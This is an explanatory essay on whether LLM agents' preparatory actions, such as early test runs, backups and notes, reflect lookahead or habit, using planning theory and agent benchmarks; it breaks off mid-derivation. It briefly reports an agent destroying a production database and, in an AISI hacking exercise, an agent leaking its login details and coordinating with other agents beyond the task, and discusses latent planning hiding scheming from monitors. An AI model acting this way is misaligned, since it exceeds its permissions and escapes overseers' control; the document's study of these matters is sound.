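# Preparatory actions as evidence that language-model agents look ahead

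## Agent logs and the question of lookahead

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing actions, such as running a command or opening a file, and reading the results. Agents write software, analyse data and search the web, sometimes over hundreds of actions. Some of these actions are preparatory, meaning roughly that their main benefit comes through a later step. For example, an agent may copy a database before changing it, or look up a fact that it will need only twenty steps later. Such actions would usually be taken as a sign that a person was thinking ahead. That inference is less safe for an agent, because several different processes can lead a model to prepare at the right time, and the record of the run may look the same for all of them.

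### How an agent runs

A language model on its own only continues text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in ordinary software, called the scaffold, which supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory and carries out the actions the model chooses. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. The model then writes its reasoning, followed by either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a request to run the command that lists files. After a tool call, the scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the end of the text and sends the whole text back to the model, which reasons and chooses again. The loop stops when the model answers the user without requesting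 another tool.

Codex's requests are stateless, so the model keeps nothing from one step to the next except what is in the text. This matters for preparation because a finding from step 3 that the agent needs at step 9 has to survive in the text or in a file the agent can reopen. On long runs, the finding may be lost from the text, because the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary once the text nears the limit of what the model can take in. Anthropic warns in the documentation for its own agent software that specific instructions from early in a conversation can be lost this way.

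The habit of interleaving reasoning with action has an earlier source in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which had a model alternate between written thoughts and actions. At time t, the agent has a context c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_t), the observations and actions so far, and picks its next action from a probability distribution π(a_t | c_t). *ReAct* added sentences to the set of possible actions. A written thought only lengthens the context on which later choices depend and changes nothing in the outside world. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that this loop was the main control structure in seven.

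The ordered log of one run, with the model's reasoning, its actions and the results it received, is the trajectory.

### A ten-step log

Suppose a user asks an agent to rename a column in a database and to update the code that depends on it. A competent run might go like this:

1. List the files in the project.
2. Search for every use of the column.
3. Run the tests to record which already fail.
4. Back up the database.
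5. Rename the column.
6. Edit the first file that uses the old name.
7. Edit the second file.
8. Run the tests and see two failures.
9. Compare with step 3 and find that one failure is old.
10. Fix the new one.

The purposes in this list, such as "to record which already fail", are a human reader's interpretation. At step 3, the log itself may contain only a command that runs the tests and the command's output.

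The search for every use of the column (step 2) finds the places the agent edits in steps 6 and 7. The agent first uses the early test run (step 3) in step 9, where the results keep it from investigating a failure that its edits did not cause. The rename succeeds, so the agent never uses the backup (step 4), which would have mattered only if the rename had damaged the data.

Perhaps the model looked ahead. Before running the tests, it may have represented, in some form, a later point at which tests would fail and it would have to distinguish failures it had caused from those that already existed, and this may have led it to run the tests.

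The agent may instead have repeated a routine. *SERA* (2026), a paper on building coding agents, describes trajectories as the training data for such agents, and a model that has learned from thousands of runs in which the tests come first may run the tests first in any folder that has some. In a sample run in Anthropic's documentation, an agent asked to fix some failing tests also starts by running the tests, but it needs the output at the very next step, to know what to fix. In the column task, the first test run becomes useful much later, and a model that carried the routine over from tasks like the one in the documentation would benefit without having foreseen it.

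An agent may also take a preparatory step because its instructions told it to. Rombaut gives "always run tests before committing" as an example of a line a developer might put in CLAUDE.md, a file of project rules whose contents Anthropic's software sends to the model again with every request. The scaffold's code can also impose the step, for instance through a fixed cycle of generating, testing and repairing. Someone who reads the actions and results without the standing instructions cannot rule out these explanations. Rombaut makes the related complaint that several published studies of trajectories ran different models in different scaffolds, so nobody can tell whether the model or the scaffold produced a given behaviour.

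Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, come closer to separating the model's effect from the prompt's. They tested six models on the same 500 bug-fixing tasks, using one minimal scaffold whose prompt only recommends testing edge cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote a new test file in 2.4% of the tasks and MiniMax M2 in 98.6%, a gap that must come largely from the models. The prompt also had a large effect. GPT-5.2 began writing a test file on 93.2% of the tasks when instructed to, and Kimi K2 Thinking stopped writing one on 68.0% when instructed not to. The number of solved tasks changed by no more than 13 out of 500 for any model, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

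A model that writes tests on nearly every task, even though they seem to help so little, seems more likely to be following a routine than estimating the later benefit. This evidence is only suggestive, because the data for Kimi K2 Thinking are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points when it stops writing tests, and a test may well look worthwhile in advance even if it turns out not to be.

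### Lookahead and habit

The vocabulary for this contrast comes largely from psychology and neuroscience. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, call behaviour goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of what the action leads to and if the outcome is desirable at the moment of choice. In the computational version, the decision-maker searches a tree whose root is the current state and whose branches are possible actions and the states that follow from them. Habitual behaviour needs no search, because it has been reinforced by past reward regardless of what the outcome is worth now. Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025), in *Motivational control of habits*, describe a common model of habitual behaviour as the retrieval of cached action values, which are stored estimates of how well an action tends to turn out.

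For agents, lookahead means representing possible later steps or outcomes and letting them affect the choice of action. A habit is a learned tendency to take an action in a kind of situation, without representing its later outcome at the time. Both conditions for lookahead are necessary. If a model's internal activity contains information about step 9, but the model would have run the early tests without that information, it did not look ahead in choosing them. Anticipating a single step is enough, so the agent need not search through many futures.

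That makes it looser than the standard in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which requires an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. The paper studies a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The network learned by reward, with no explicit model of the game. The researchers could read planned box movements from its internal activity and steer its moves by changing those plans, even though such training might be expected to produce habits. A behavior learned in training therefore isn't necessarily a habit, since training can produce lookahead as well. Instructions don't settle the question either. A model told to make backups may make them blindly, or it may skip one when the database is empty and disposable.

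### Where the lookahead could take place

Sometimes the lookahead would be visible in the log. Just before the early test run, the model might write that some tests probably fail already and that it will want the list for comparison. This sentence is then in the context when the model picks its action, but it may not have affected the choice. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced *ReAct*'s success in AlfWorld, a text game of household chores, to the similarity between the worked examples in its prompts and the new task, rather than to the content of the written reasoning. This finding concerns an older way of prompting, and current agents may depend much more on their reasoning. Readers also cannot always see the reasoning. In the Codex log that Bolin prints, the reasoning entry consists of a short summary and an encrypted block.

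A model might also represent later steps without writing anything down. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave the model Qwen-3 14B the words "Someone who handles financial records is", which it continues with "an". They found that internal features representing "accountant" were already active at that point, and when they switched such features off, the model got "an" right less often. Under their definition, a representation counts as latent planning only if it causes the later word and also shapes the words that lead up to it. It isn't enough that the later word can be predicted from the model's activity, because the output of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 is highly predictable even though the model has no plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) draws much the same distinction between information about the future that researchers can detect inside a model and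 information that causally drives what it writes. The model looks only a word or so ahead in the "accountant" example, and even the larger Qwen-3 models seldom planned far ahead in rhyming couplets. To plan a test run for use six tool calls later, an agent would have to look much further ahead.

Finally, lookahead can be built into the scaffold. In the planner that *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) describes, a language model proposes K promising actions, a second model (a world model) predicts the state each would lead to, and the first model chooses among the predicted results. This takes K + 2 model calls per step, so with K = 5 it makes seven times as many calls as the plain loop. *Seer* (2026) equips research agents with a similar simulator that predicts what a tool would return. Agents like these look ahead at least one step by design, which anyone can confirm from the code. In an agent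 that runs the plain loop, any lookahead has to come from the model.

### What hangs on the answer

In familiar situations, the distinction between habit and lookahead may make no practical difference. A habit that formed because early test runs kept helping will lead to the same action as lookahead would, with less computation. But *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* explains that a habitual system cannot adapt its behaviour to a changed environment until it has directly experienced the long-term consequences. Suppose that in one project the tests write to the live database, or that a backup would fill the disk and bring the service down. An agent working from habit would run the tests or make the backup anyway. Habit is also unlikely to produce preparations that were rare in training, such as noting the settings of an obscure instrument before recalibrating it.

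Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) state the point mathematically in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*. They consider an agent that scores each available action by some step-wise measure and always picks the one with the highest score. Whenever the agent scores one action above another, then for any M, however large, there is an environment consistent with those scores in which the agent's total return is zero and the best course of action earns at least M. In some environments, one step of accurate lookahead is enough to achieve the best return.

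The proof doesn't settle how good the scores are. If they reflected long-run returns, as well-learned cached values do in the environments where the agent learned them, the greedy choice would be right in those environments. The result rules out only a guarantee that this will hold in every new environment. Wang and colleagues also observed the failure in a task where the agent answers questions by moving through a graph of facts. Agents that scored one step at a time often took a first move that looked good but ended badly. Their default model was the small Llama 3.1 8B, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often today's agents fail.

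Poor preparation can lead to data loss. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that the backups restored only part of the data.

The answer also matters for supervision. Anthropic's software lets developers approve or block each tool call before it runs, or automatically approve whole classes of calls, such as reading and searching files. A reviewer who saw each step of the column log separately would probably approve them all. But an agent might copy a database either as a precaution before a risky change or to send the data somewhere it should not go, and at step 4 the reviewer could not tell which. A backup made out of habit has no further purpose for the reviewer to miss, but if the model chose it with later steps in view, the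 reviewer needs to know what those steps are before they happen. The model's written reasoning may reveal them, though Hanna and Ameisen raise the concern that latent planning could let a model scheme without alerting outside monitors.

Checking only the finished product is not enough because, as *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026) points out, an agent can reach a correct result by a fragile or badly grounded route. Researchers therefore have to read whole trajectories, and there is a lot to read. The case study in the UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 runs on 71 hacking exercises, and many of the transcripts are as long as a novel.

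## What makes an action preparatory

Finding preparation in a trajectory requires a rule for which steps count. A log does not record why the agent took each step, so it is safer to start with what each step produced and which later steps used it. Researchers in automated planning, who write programs that find sequences of actions to reach a goal, have had a precise notion of this relationship since the 1970s.

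### Causal links

A classical planning problem consists of the facts that are true at the start, the facts that should be true at the end, and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true for it to succeed, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (2024) defines a causal link as a triple ⟨a_p, f, a_c⟩, in which the producer action a_p achieves a fact f that the consumer action a_c needs as a precondition. In the paper's example, a robot moves to a location, and being there lets it prepare an object.

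McAllester and Rosenblatt (1991), in *Systematic Nonlinear Planning*, built a planner on this idea, starting from Austin Tate's NONLIN. Such planners begin with a plan that contains only a start and a goal. They pick a precondition that nothing supplies yet, find an action that would supply it, and record a link from that action to the step that needs it. They also look for threats, which are steps that could fall between the two and undo the precondition, and move each threat before the supplying action or after the step that needs it. According to *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning* (2026), the plan is complete once every precondition has a link with no threats.

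Such a planner adds a step because a later step needs its effect, so the link exists before the action. In an agent's log, the reader draws the link afterwards. A link from step 3 to step 9 of the column log means that step 9 used the product of step 3, but it doesn't show whether anything like step 9 influenced the choice of step 3.

The classical notion also needs widening for agents. The agent learned which file to edit by searching for the column, but the search did not supply a precondition in the strict sense, because the edit at step 6 would have worked without it. For an agent, the f in the triple can therefore be a piece of information as well as a fact about the world. The idea of a threat still applies, since the link would break if the scaffold summarised the early text and dropped the list of failing tests before step 9.

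### Payoff delay

The payoff delay of a preparatory action is the number of steps from the action to the first step that uses its product. In the column log the delays are:

| Step | Product | Used at | Payoff delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Search for the column | Places to edit | Steps 6 and 7 | 4 (5 to the second use) |
| 3. Run the tests | List of old failures | Step 9 | 6 |
| 4. Back up the database | Copy of the data | Never | None |

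Delays in published logs are often shorter. In *TrajEvolve*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) print a ten-step log, numbered from 0, in which an agent has to put a clean knife on a side table in AlfWorld. They removed each step in turn, replayed the other actions and recorded which of them had become impossible. Without walking to the countertop (step 4), the agent cannot take the knife (step 5), a delay of one step. Without taking the knife, it cannot clean it (step 7), a delay of two. The walks to the sink and to the side table each make the next step possible.

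Replay works for actions that change the world but fails for actions that only gather information, because the recorded later actions remain possible without them. Wen and colleagues keep all such steps. *AGORA* (2026), a paper on shortening agents' prompts, describes a method that can detect some of the links between information-gathering steps and later actions. It deletes a past step from the agent's history and lets the model choose its next action again. In one example, an agent picks up a metal block at step 4 and is due to put it in a cold bath at step 12. With step 4 deleted from the history, the model looks at the block instead. Deleting step 6, in which the agent looks at the thermometer, changes nothing. The method removes only the record of a step, so the block is still in the agent's hand. The experiment therefore shows that the agent relies on the record, but it doesn't measure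 the value of the original action.

A third approach is to have a language model link the rounds of a log. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 link two rounds only if the later one used something concrete from the earlier one, such as a name or a number. In their example, an agent has to find out who founded SAGE Publishing and who set up its first office in London. Round 2 finds the founder. Round 3 uses her name to frame a search that turns up nothing new, round 4 finds the London office, and round 5 combines the founder and the office into an answer. The payoff delay of round 2 is one round if any use counts, and three if the use has to contribute to the answer. Counting any use is simpler, but it can understate how far ahead an action prepared.

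Such links also depend on the annotator. When two other annotators redid the work, their agreement with GPT-5.4 on which rounds to keep was 0.87 and 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement. A payoff delay computed from a log is an estimate, and the error is likely to be larger for information than for physical objects.

### Would the run have gone worse without it?

A later step may use something it could easily have done without. The definition therefore needs a counterfactual condition: if the agent had skipped the action and carried on from there, its expected success would have been lower or its expected cost higher. Write U for the value of a run, meaning its success minus its costs, and c for the context at the moment of choice. An action a meets the condition if

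E[U | c, a] > E[U | c, skip a].

Planning researchers have long used a simpler version of this test. *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024) calls a set of actions redundant if the plan still works without it, and calls a plan perfectly justified if it has no redundant set. Deciding whether a plan is perfectly justified is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large plans. *ACPBench* (2024), a set of test questions about planning, notes that checking whether a single action is redundant is easy.

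However, removing one action at a time can make an unnecessary action look necessary. Wen and colleagues give the example of an agent that goes to a cabinet, opens it, walks to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes out some clothes. If only the return is removed, the agent cannot take the clothes, so the return looks necessary. But the agent needed to return only because it had walked away, and the task still succeeds if both walks are removed.

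The counterfactual condition concerns how the agent would have acted if the earlier action had been removed. Without the search at step 2 of the column log, the agent would have had to find the places it edited at steps 6 and 7 some other way, and might have missed one. Replaying the log without the search doesn't show this, because the recorded edits still work.

Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, ran an experiment of this kind on a search agent built on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For 1,000 questions, they deleted the documents the agent had read, one at a time, and let it continue from that point. One question asked for the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. An early passage named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party, so a reader given only that passage could not answer the question. The agent put her name into its next query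 and found the party. In 35.7% of 23,322 document readings, the document did not help a reader who saw it alone, but on balance the agent did worse without it. The share was 27.2% under another measure of immediate usefulness.

These percentages probably reflect some chance variation. They come from comparing one run with one rerun, and a small change in the text can change what a model does, regardless of what the deleted document contained. The experiment does show that a document's immediate usefulness is a poor guide to its later usefulness, since the correlation between the two was close to zero (−0.026).

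The backup at step 4 fails any test based on a single run, because this run would have ended the same way without it. But the agent could not know that at step 4. Suppose a hundred runs are identical up to that point, and the rename then damages the data in two of them. The backup restores the data in those two and goes unused in the other 98. It would be odd to call the same action a preparation in two runs and a waste in 98 when the agent had the same information in all of them. A precaution has to be judged by its expected benefit, weighing the chance of damage and the loss averted against the resources the copy uses. This is why the condition compares expected values, and why the producer of a causal link may have a consumer that never appears in the log.

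In training, Wen and colleagues reduce the reward of a successful run in proportion to its share of redundant steps. In the column task, the same rule would penalise the backup in each of the 98 runs where nothing went wrong. Penalising precautions hardly matters in AlfWorld, where there is little to guard against, but it seems a bad way to train an agent that works on live databases.

### The coin and the key

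Nearly every useful action helps some later step. Editing the first file at step 6 helps the tests pass at step 8, but the edit is itself part of the task. A choice condition excludes such cases by requiring that, when the agent took the action, another available action looked likely to achieve more immediately. Running the tests at step 3 meets this condition because it fulfilled none of the request, while renaming the column would have fulfilled half of it.

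The choice condition requires some measure of immediate progress. In AlfWorld, as Wen and colleagues set it up, the only reward comes at the end, so every earlier action earns zero and no alternative offers a larger immediate reward. In a software task, a reader can count the completed parts of the request. For an open-ended research question, readers may not agree on any measure, which would make the condition hard to apply.

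When rewards can be counted, an action's horizon can be defined as the number of steps one has to count before the action comes out best. Let Q_h(a) be the total reward over the next h steps, including the present one, if the agent takes action a now and then acts as well as possible. The horizon of a is the smallest h for which Q_h(a) is greater than Q_h(b) for every other available action b. This is a working definition rather than an established one.

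Suppose an agent at step 1 can take either a coin worth 1 or a key that opens a door worth 5 at step 4, but not both. Nothing else in the environment has any value.

| Steps counted (h) | Coin | Key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 5 |

Taking the key beats taking the coin only if we count at least four steps, so the key's horizon is 4. Its payoff delay is 3, because the delay leaves out the present step. The two numbers can differ by much more. If the key opened two doors worth 0.8 each, at steps 4 and 9, its payoff delay would still be 3, but its horizon would be 9, because taking the key would not beat taking the coin until we counted nine steps.

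The table gives later rewards the same value as present ones. If each step of delay instead multiplies a reward's value by γ, the key is worth 5γ³, which exceeds the coin's value of 1 only when γ is above about 0.585. An agent impatient enough to have a lower γ would be right to take the coin, however far ahead it looked.

A horizon of 4 is a property of the rewards, whatever process led the agent to choose the key. As with the early test run, that process could have been lookahead, a cached value or a standing instruction. An agent might also look four steps ahead, wrongly conclude that the door is bolted, and take the coin. The horizon rules out only one explanation for choosing the key, that the agent correctly added up the rewards over fewer than four steps and picked the larger total.

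### Hard cases

In the knife log, the agent takes the knife before cleaning it, but the game doesn't let an agent clean a knife it isn't holding, so the correct order is very little evidence that the agent looked ahead. Partial-order planners are useful here because they record only the orderings a plan needs. In the column task, steps 2, 3 and 4 could come in any order. The search could even wait until after the rename, since the code would still contain the old name. The test run and the backup have to come before the rename, because afterwards there is no old state left to test or copy. So the test run had to happen before the rename at step 5, although nothing would use its results until step 9. An agent that only reacts to needs as they arise can still do the search in time, but by the time it needs the old test results, it can get them only by restoring a backup. Preparations with early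 deadlines are therefore better evidence of looking ahead than preparations that could have waited.

An early action can help later by luck without being preparatory. Suppose an agent opens a settings file at step 2 because it is the first in the folder, and a value in the file solves a problem at step 20. There is a causal link with a payoff delay of 18, and the run would have gone worse without it. But at step 2 this file was no more promising than any other, so the expected benefit was small and the action fails the counterfactual condition. A reader of one log will often miss this, because the later use makes the early step look purposeful. Many runs of similar tasks would show whether opening such files tends to help. For the same reason, the 35.7% figure in *Bridge Evidence* is not the share of the agent's actions that were preparatory. The agent chose its queries, but it did not choose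 which of the ten documents on each page of results would turn out to matter.

**Wasted preparation.** Before it found the knife, the agent in AlfWorld opened two drawers, one empty and the other holding a spoon. Wen and colleagues label all four steps redundant, which is correct in hindsight. But the knife's location was unknown and a drawer is a sensible place to look, so the search was reasonable preparation when judged by its expected benefit. The failed search in the SAGE log is similar. Chen, Zhang and colleagues treat it as a dead end because their rules exclude links of the kind "that was unhelpful, so try something else". Yet the agent's next written thought is that the search added nothing new and that it should go to the company's own history page, so the failure may well have improved the next choice.

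In *Pre-Crastination*, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2014) asked students to pick up one of two buckets and carry it to the end of an alley, choosing whichever was easier. The students tended to choose the bucket closer to the start, even though they had to carry it farther. After nine experiments, the researchers concluded that people hurry to complete part of a task even when doing so takes extra effort, and named this tendency pre-crastination.

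The preference for the near bucket does not seem to be simple impulsiveness. Angleton, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-crastination and path planning*, report that it persisted when students had to wait up to four seconds before setting off, and that taking the near bucket did not save any time. They think the most promising explanation is that once people finish a subgoal, they no longer have to remember it. In a related experiment, people were more likely to pick up a near bucket early when they also had to remember a list.

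The bucket case shows that the counterfactual condition is incomplete. The student would fail the task without picking up a bucket, but picking it up so early was wasteful. To count the timing of an action as preparatory, one has to compare it with taking the same kind of action later. For example, an agent that reads twelve files at the start of a run should be compared with one that opens each file when it needs it. The early reader may do worse because the scaffold may have replaced the files with a summary by the time they matter, or better if the instruction to read them would otherwise have been lost. Doing a task early can be a sensible response to limited memory, in agents as in people, so the comparison has to include the burden of remembering the task until later.

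### Preparing for tasks that have not arrived

In all these cases the later step belongs to the same task. Robotics researchers have studied preparation for tasks that nobody has assigned yet. Dhakal, Talukder and Stein (2023), in *Anticipatory Planning*, consider a household robot that receives one task at a time in a home that stays as the robot leaves it. Asked to clear the dining table, the robot could put a dirty plate on the desk, which is quickest, or in the sink, which makes it easier to wash the plate later. Among the end states s that complete the present task, the robot should choose the one that minimises

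V_s(s₀) + Σ P(τ′) V_τ′(s),

where V_s(s₀) is the cost of getting from the present state s₀ to s, P(τ′) is the probability that the next task is τ′, V_τ′(s) is the cost of doing that task from s, and the sum runs over all possible next tasks.

Suppose that putting the plate on the desk takes 2 units of effort and putting it in the sink takes 3, and that washing it later would take 4 from the desk and 1 from the sink. If the next task is washing the plate with probability p, and other tasks take the same effort either way, the expected totals to compare are 2 + 4p for the desk and 3 + p for the sink. The sink is better whenever p is above one third. In that case, the choice condition is met because the desk takes less effort now, and the counterfactual condition is met because the sink has the lower expected total. Since these totals are averages over possible tasks, the sink remains the right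 choice even if the next request turns out to be for a glass of water.

The objective counts only one future task because longer sequences take a lot of computation. Later work, including *Anticipatory Task and Motion Planning* (2024) and *Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments* (2024), uses the same limit. The objective therefore assigns no value to a preparatory action that helps only two tasks later, just as an agent that counts three steps assigns no value to the key.

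Dhakal and colleagues reserve "preparation" for a robot that has no present task. The objective then has no term for the present task, and the robot looks for the state with the lowest expected future cost, ignoring the effort of preparing. This is narrower than the sense used for agents, where preparation competes with other work. In simulated worlds of coloured blocks, anticipatory planning reduced total costs by 5%, and letting the robot prepare beforehand reduced them by 11%.

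The full objective does not determine how the robot makes its choice. Calculating the sum while the robot runs is usually too slow, so Dhakal and colleagues trained a neural network on worked-out examples to estimate it. The robot considers several places to put the plate, adds the network's estimate to the cost of each, and chooses the place with the lowest total. It looks ahead to the end of the current task and relies on something close to a cached value for everything after that.

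## Fetching information and setting up preconditions early

Agents prepare mainly by learning a fact that a later step will use, or by changing something so that a later action can succeed. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis et al., 2024) includes a short log in which an agent does both. A user wants to send a text message, but the phone's cellular service is off. The agent asks the user for the missing details, looks up the recipient's number in the contacts and tries to send the message, but gets a connection error. It then switches on cellular service and sends the message successfully.

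The agent got the number before it tried to send anything, but it dealt with the cellular service only after the error. Much of what such logs can show about lookahead depends on whether the agent acts before an attempt or only after an error.

### Searching for something in particular

Looking up the number is a search for something known to be needed later. The messaging tool's description lists a phone number as an input, so the agent could work backwards from the message to the number. The payoff delay is one call if the failed attempt counts as a use of the number, and three calls if only the successful one does.

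Working backwards by one step is a modest form of lookahead, and the log isn't enough to establish that the model did it. A model that has seen many similar requests may have learned to search the contacts whenever a user wants to text someone.

A missing phone number stops the agent because the tool can't run without one, but other gaps in an agent's information go unnoticed. Some tasks in ToolSandbox depend on the current time, which the agent can get from a tool. In one log, OpenAI's GPT-4o made up the time instead. In another, GPT-4 needed the timestamp for next Friday at 5 p.m. and shifted the current time by 6 days and 16 hours without checking what day it was. A wrong time is still a valid number, so the tools accept it without an error. An agent that fetches the time in such a task therefore can't be reacting to a failure, although it may be acting from habit.

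Skipping a search can be reasonable. Lu and colleagues found that larger models tended to recall the coordinates of famous landmarks from memory, while smaller ones looked them up. A fetch is useful only if the model lacks the information or there is reason to doubt it, and a log doesn't record what information the model already had.

### Exploring at the start of a task

Agents also gather information before they have a particular use for it. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a scaffold for coding projects that take many sessions. In a typical session, the agent writes that it will start by getting its bearings. It prints the name of the current folder, reads a progress file and a list of features, and looks through the history of changes. It then chooses an unfinished feature to work on. The scaffold's instructions prescribe these first steps, so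 they are not evidence that the agent foresaw a need for the files.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave similar instructions to agents in a hacking exercise in July 2026. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompt, which told the agents to start with the challenge description and any instruction files, examine every file in the challenge folder, look for hidden files, and run independent tool calls in parallel, for example by reading several files at once. The last instruction can also cause early fetching, because an agent that reads five files in one batch will have some of them long before it uses them.

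Exploration is weak evidence of lookahead, even when nobody asks the agent to explore. Listing the files in a folder helps with almost any task, so an agent can benefit from doing it routinely without representing any specific later step. This holds even if a file only becomes useful much later, since that may happen by luck. A search for something specific that the agent needs only much later would be stronger evidence, because such a search would help with few tasks.

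### Notes for a later session

Some of the clearest preparations are notes that an agent writes for when it no longer has the earlier text. In Anthropic's coding projects, for example, each new session starts with no memory of the previous ones.

Its solution was to have the first session write files for the others. According to ZenML, a company that keeps a database of such systems, that session uses a special prompt to have the model create a progress file, an initial commit and a script that starts the application. An account of a talk by AI Engineer (2026), a conference, also describes a list of features, each with a flag that records whether it passes its tests. The team stored this list as JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite it in that format. In planning terms, a later session that might overwrite the list is a threat to the causal link between the list and the sessions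 that depend on it, and the format helps protect that link.

In this design, the developers looked ahead rather than the agents. They had reason to, because Anthropic found that without the initial setup, agents tried to do too much at once, ran out of context in the middle of a feature, and left it half-built and undocumented. At least in those runs, the agents did not reliably leave what the next session would need.

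Anthropic gives similar advice for long scientific tasks. It recommends a progress file that works like lab notes, with standing instructions for the agent to update it continuously. The most important entries record failed approaches, so that the agent doesn't try them again in later sessions. In the example entry, the agent records that one method could not handle a set of equations and that it switched to another. Such an entry fits the definition of a preparatory action well, because the agent already knows about the failure and writing it down does nothing for the calculation in progress. Here too, though, the agent is following instructions when it writes the entry.

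Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, saw Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write notes that Devin's instructions had probably not requested. According to *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (2025), a post that summarises Cognition's report, the company had to rewrite Devin for Sonnet 4.5 because the model put its thoughts and observations into files and summarised its work aggressively as it neared the limit of its context. Cognition called the way the model managed its context one of the "fascinating behaviors" it had discovered. If Devin's instructions had already asked for such files, Cognition would have had less need to rebuild the agent around them.

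That makes instruction an unlikely explanation for these notes, but it doesn't rule out habit. The same post speculates that Anthropic trained the model on the routines of Claude Code, its own coding agent. If so, helper agents would pass information through files because they had done so in training, and the summaries near the limit would come from training too.

The model wrote more summaries when it was about to lose the text, but this timing doesn't establish lookahead, because a habit could also depend on how much text the model had already used. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Sonnet 4.5 also finished tasks prematurely as it approached its limit, a tendency that some people called "context anxiety". A good forecast of the remaining work and space would not have led it to stop too early, so this looks more like a response to a cue, though it could also be lookahead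 based on a bad estimate.

Notes are hard to judge afterwards because the agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next, as Anthropic observes of its models' memory. A note the agent never reads may still have been a sensible precaution, like the unused backup in the column task. The agent may also have written fifty notes indiscriminately and later needed one of them.

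In AISI's exercise, one agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the agent had deliberately leaked its own account's login details so that others could find them. The exercise had not called for any of this. The benefit came in other agents' runs, so someone reading the first agent's log would find no later step that used the messages and might dismiss them as wasted effort.

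These messages seem better evidence of lookahead than Sonnet 4.5's summaries. Training data probably contains few examples of agents leaving login details for other agents on the same test, and the messages were addressed to later readers. But this is a single case, and a model could have adapted the general practice of writing handover notes for colleagues.

### Anticipation and repair

ToolSandbox was an early test of how agents handle preconditions that the user doesn't mention. It has 1,032 tasks and 34 tools for things like messaging, reminders and weather, and a language model simulates the user. Some tools work only if the simulated phone is in the right state, which other tools can change. For example, sending a message requires cellular service, and looking up a share price requires Wi-Fi. The preconditions can be nested, since an agent can't switch on cellular service, Wi-Fi or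 location service while the phone is in low battery mode.

Lu and colleagues write that agents can discover these dependencies only through trial and error. That seems too strong. According to the messaging tool's description, sending fails with a connection error if cellular service is off, and an agent could first use another tool to check whether the service is on. The two columns below show two ways to complete the task from the start of this section, omitting the conversation with the user. The right-hand column follows the published log, and the left-hand column is a constructed alternative.

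| Call | Anticipation | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check cellular service: it is off | Look up the number |
| 2 | Switch on cellular service | Send the message: connection error |
| 3 | Look up the number | Switch on cellular service |
| 4 | Send the message | Send the message |

Switching on the service makes the final call possible in both columns, but only the agent on the left did so before anything had gone wrong. The agent on the right had already received an error message showing what was missing. A learned tendency to switch on the connection after a connection error would produce the right-hand agent's behaviour without any lookahead.

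The benchmark's score does not separate the two. For each task, Lu and colleagues defined milestones, which are events that have to occur in a successful run. Here there are four: cellular service is on, the agent has searched the contacts correctly, it has called the messaging tool with the right inputs, and the message is in the phone's database. The first two can come in either order, but both have to precede the third, and the fourth comes last. The score is

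max over f of (1/m) Σ sim(v_i, s_f(i)),

where m is the number of milestones, v_i is the i-th milestone, s_f(i) is the point in the run that f matches to it, and sim measures how well they agree on a scale from 0 to 1. The matching f has to respect the required order. In the right-hand column, the milestone for calling the messaging tool matches the second attempt, and the failed one drops out of the calculation. Both runs score 1.

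Counting calls would not help either, although Lu and colleagues publish a separate count of turns to measure efficiency. Both columns contain four calls, because the left includes a check where the right includes a failed attempt. A reader has to see whether the agent switched on the service before or after the first error that mentioned it.

Even then, repair doesn't imply that the agent failed to look ahead. Suppose the service is off with probability q. Not counting the search for the number, an agent that tries to send first needs one call if the service is on and three if it is off, an average of 1 + 2q. An agent that checks first needs two calls or three, an average of 2 + q. Trying first takes fewer calls on average unless q is 1, when the two are equal. An agent that accurately compared the two options would therefore try sending first and risk a failure.

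The comparison changes if failure does damage. Let L be the extra cost of a failed attempt, measured in calls. Checking first is then better when

q > 1/(1 + L).

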